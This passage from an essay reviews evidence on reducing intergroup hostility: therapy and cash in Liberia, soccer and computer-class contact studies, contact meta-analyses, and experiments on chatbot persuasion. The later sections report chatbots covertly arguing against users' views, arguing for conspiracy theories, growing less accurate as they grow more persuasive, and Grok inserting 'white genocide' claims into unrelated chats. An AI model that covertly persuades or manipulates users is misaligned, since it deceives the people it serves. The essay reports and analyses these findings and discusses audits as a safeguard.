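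Blattman and colleagues suggest that cash helped the effects of therapy last by giving the men more time to practise. A man who could pay for food, a room and decent clothes could keep up his new habits for months after the sessions ended. This explanation fits the one-year results, when the effect of therapy alone had mostly gone. The ten-year results support it less, because by then therapy alone had nearly caught up with therapy plus cash, and the difference between them was too small for the trial to detect. The one-year figure for therapy alone may have been unusually low by chance. Blattman and colleagues now doubt that such programmes need the cash, and suggest that a few follow-up sessions might work as well for less money.

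It is less clear whether the men's values changed. After ten years, the men who had received both therapy and cash were more patient and had better mental health, including higher self-esteem. The evidence that they had more self-control was weaker. Although a new identity was one of the programme's main aims, Blattman and colleagues found "no evidence of identity and value change", and they caution that identity is hard to measure. The men may have stolen less because they thought further ahead, even if they didn't see theft as any worse than before. Their neighbours benefit either way, but a villager who becomes more patient could still want the shrine and might plan more carefully to get it.

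The trial also studied crime rather than a feud between groups, and it relied on the men's own reports. After one year, a Liberian researcher spent several days getting to know 240 of them and found no sign that those who had received therapy were hiding more than the others. A single payment worth three months' earnings is very different from lifelong security, so the failure of cash alone does not show that abundance would fail.

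### Football teams and computer classes

Hostile groups may need to meet each other as well as a counsellor. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice if the two sides meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. Sports teams satisfy these conditions fairly well.

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied Christian amateur players whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, many of whom believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Each team received three extra players for a two-month league, chosen at random to be either fellow Christians or Muslims who had also lost their homes.

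Six months after the league ended, Christians who had played with Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims than those who had not. They were also 26 points more likely to have voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Some mixed teams later recruited Muslims they had not played with before, so the change extended beyond their three original Muslim teammates.

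But it did not clearly extend to Muslims outside the league. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use a voucher at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslims for Christian suffering as much as before. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, a real but fairly abstract change of attitude. The comparison between acquaintances and strangers is imperfect, since driving 40 minutes to Mosul takes more effort and courage than voting for a fellow player.

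Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. They offered some of 849 young men a 16-week computer course, in either a mixed class or a single-religion one. The course left prejudice unchanged, even in mixed classes. Scacco and Warren then gave each man ten small banknotes, worth about 50 US cents in total, to divide with another participant whose first name revealed his religion.

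| Group | Notes given to own religion | Notes given to other religion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 2.57 | 2.38 | 0.19 |
| Class of one religion | 3.16 | 2.62 | 0.54 |
| Mixed class | 2.99 | 2.83 | 0.17 |

Men from mixed classes favoured their own religion much less than men from single-religion classes did, but no less than men who had taken no course. Mixing seems to have prevented the extra favouritism that developed when men spent four months with men of their own religion. The effect of mixing was smaller, and not statistically significant overall, when the recipient was not a classmate.

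The table also shows the effect of giving a resource, because the free computer course was a valuable benefit. The men who received it became more generous to people of both religions. Even those in single-religion classes gave the other side 0.24 notes more than men without a course did, about half of the 0.45-note increase in mixed classes. Scacco and Warren think the men's sense of good fortune may explain part of this. A benefit can therefore lead people to treat the other side better while widening the gap between how they treat the two sides.

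### How large are the effects of contact?

Reviews disagree about how much contact between groups reduces prejudice, largely because they count different studies. Clochard, in *Reducing Prejudice*, estimates an average reduction of about 0.3 standard deviations across 61 papers, but warns of signs that disappointing results went unpublished. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to avoid this problem by using only experiments that researchers had registered in advance, and only the outcomes they had named as most important. Across 41 such experiments with almost 40,000 participants, the effect of contact itself was about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 50% and 54% of people giving a tolerant answer.

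More contact does not seem to solve the problem. Programmes that lasted at least four hours did no better than the rest, and neither did face-to-face programmes that met all of Allport's conditions. In Norway, the army randomly assigned some male recruits to share rooms with women for eight weeks. The men's views about the sexes became more egalitarian, but the effect had disappeared six months later. In Kandahar, Afghanistan, prolonged contact on a vocational course did not change local people's attitudes towards migrants who had fled other parts of the country, according to Dartmouth's *Reducing Prejudice in War Zones Proves Challenging* (2024).

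Lowe also compared outcomes within the same experiments. Effects on feelings and behaviour towards the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. The exact difference is uncertain because only a few experiments measured both, but a smaller effect on the whole group fits what happened in Iraq. An upper villager who plays football with a drinker from the lower village may invite him to dinner and still want the law to stop everyone else there from drinking.

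Contact can also backfire, and Lowe predicts that about a quarter of future programmes will do some harm. In Lebanon, young people in mixed Lebanese and Syrian classes expressed less prejudice afterwards but were less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* reports that the worst results came from combining contact with lessons in empathy, although the lessons alone were promising. The researchers suggest that Lebanese participants may have felt threatened when asked to empathise with Syrians while sitting beside them.

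### What can a chatbot change?

Contact programmes require people to travel, meet and keep turning up. A chatbot can argue with millions of people at once, so persuasion could take very little effort, but how much this helps depends on what kind of view the arguments change.

Suppose an upper villager scores a ban on drinking. He multiplies the chance that drinkers will start a fight by 10, adds 3 points because he thinks drinking is wicked, and subtracts 5 for the trouble of enforcing the ban. If he puts the chance at 50%, the ban scores +3 and he supports it. A chatbot then convinces him that the chance is only 10%. The ban now scores −1 and he opposes it, though he thinks drinking is as wicked as before. His belief about fights and his view of the ban have changed, but his values have not. A neighbour who adds 8 points for wickedness could accept the 10% estimate and still support the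 ban, which would score +4.

The best-established results concern beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) helped start this line of research. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, only days after the event, and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations, compared with people who had an unrelated conversation. A written list of information had much less effect. The conversations changed beliefs about what had happened, and the effect did not differ reliably between supporters of the two main parties.

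Policy views can change too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by nearly 11. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

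Two of the other strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, relied less on facts and did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of moral concerns the listener already has, and deep canvassing encourages people to reflect on personal experience. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. People probably changed their minds mostly because they thought they had learned something, as the first villager did, though the experiments did not measure their underlying values.

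People can change how they act without changing their opinions to match. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Telling the chatbot to provide information increased its effect on attitudes more than its effect on behaviour. The young men in Kaduna likewise treated members of the other religion differently without thinking better of them.

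*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, because it concerns morality and not only facts or policy. But moral judgements can also depend on facts. A villager who learns that drinking harms nobody may condemn it less without any change in what he ultimately cares about. To show that ultimate values changed, an experiment would have to find that people's judgements changed while their beliefs about the consequences stayed the same.

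None of this is evidence that a chatbot could resolve a dispute over something sacred. Symbolic concessions seem more promising for such disputes, and they do not require anyone to stop holding the disputed thing sacred.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for their own purposes. Most persuasion experiments instead pay people to sit through an argument. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to a new chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The others used an ordinary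 version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert version had a small effect partly because its conversations included little about basic income. Four in ten participants with this version never saw the topic mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added an economics story and suggested questions to encourage it. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it usually wrote only a few sentences about it.

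Timing also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the covert argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. In a separate test, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it, and the effect was 0.17 at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

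These results suggest that unwillingness to listen is a bigger obstacle than the quality of the arguments. The upper villagers who most hate the drinkers may be the least willing to spend nine minutes hearing a case for tolerance. In Liberia, the counsellors overcame some of this reluctance by visiting men at home, and most of the counsellors had lived similar lives to the men. A chatbot could teach the same lessons far more cheaply, but it would not have that background in common with them.

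### The same methods can increase hostility

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory increased belief in it by about as much, on average, as those that argued against it reduced belief. Arguments in favour made many people slightly more willing to believe, while arguments against led a smaller number to give up the theory more completely.

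Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the conversations in their study and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot trained only to end the villages' quarrel might therefore use falsehoods, and the quarrel could return with an added grievance once the villagers found out.

Contact and therapy can serve hostile purposes. The classes in Kaduna suggest that an organiser who keeps young men with others of their own religion can increase favouritism without any propaganda. The patience and self-control that therapy teaches are useful in a militia as well as in a shop. Money can also serve hostile purposes, as the violence in Colombia's oil region suggests, but a man who fights for pay need not approve of the cause.

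Whoever runs a widely used chatbot could try to use it to change what people want. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. That attempt was easy to notice, but users may detect subtler ones too. In the basic income experiment, participants who used the covert version rated the chatbot as more biased than other participants did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

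These safeguards work only if users can switch to another chatbot and auditors can publish what they find. If the upper village's council ran the only chatbot in the valley and allowed no audits, it could use the chatbot to teach tolerance of the drinkers or to prepare its people to attack them.
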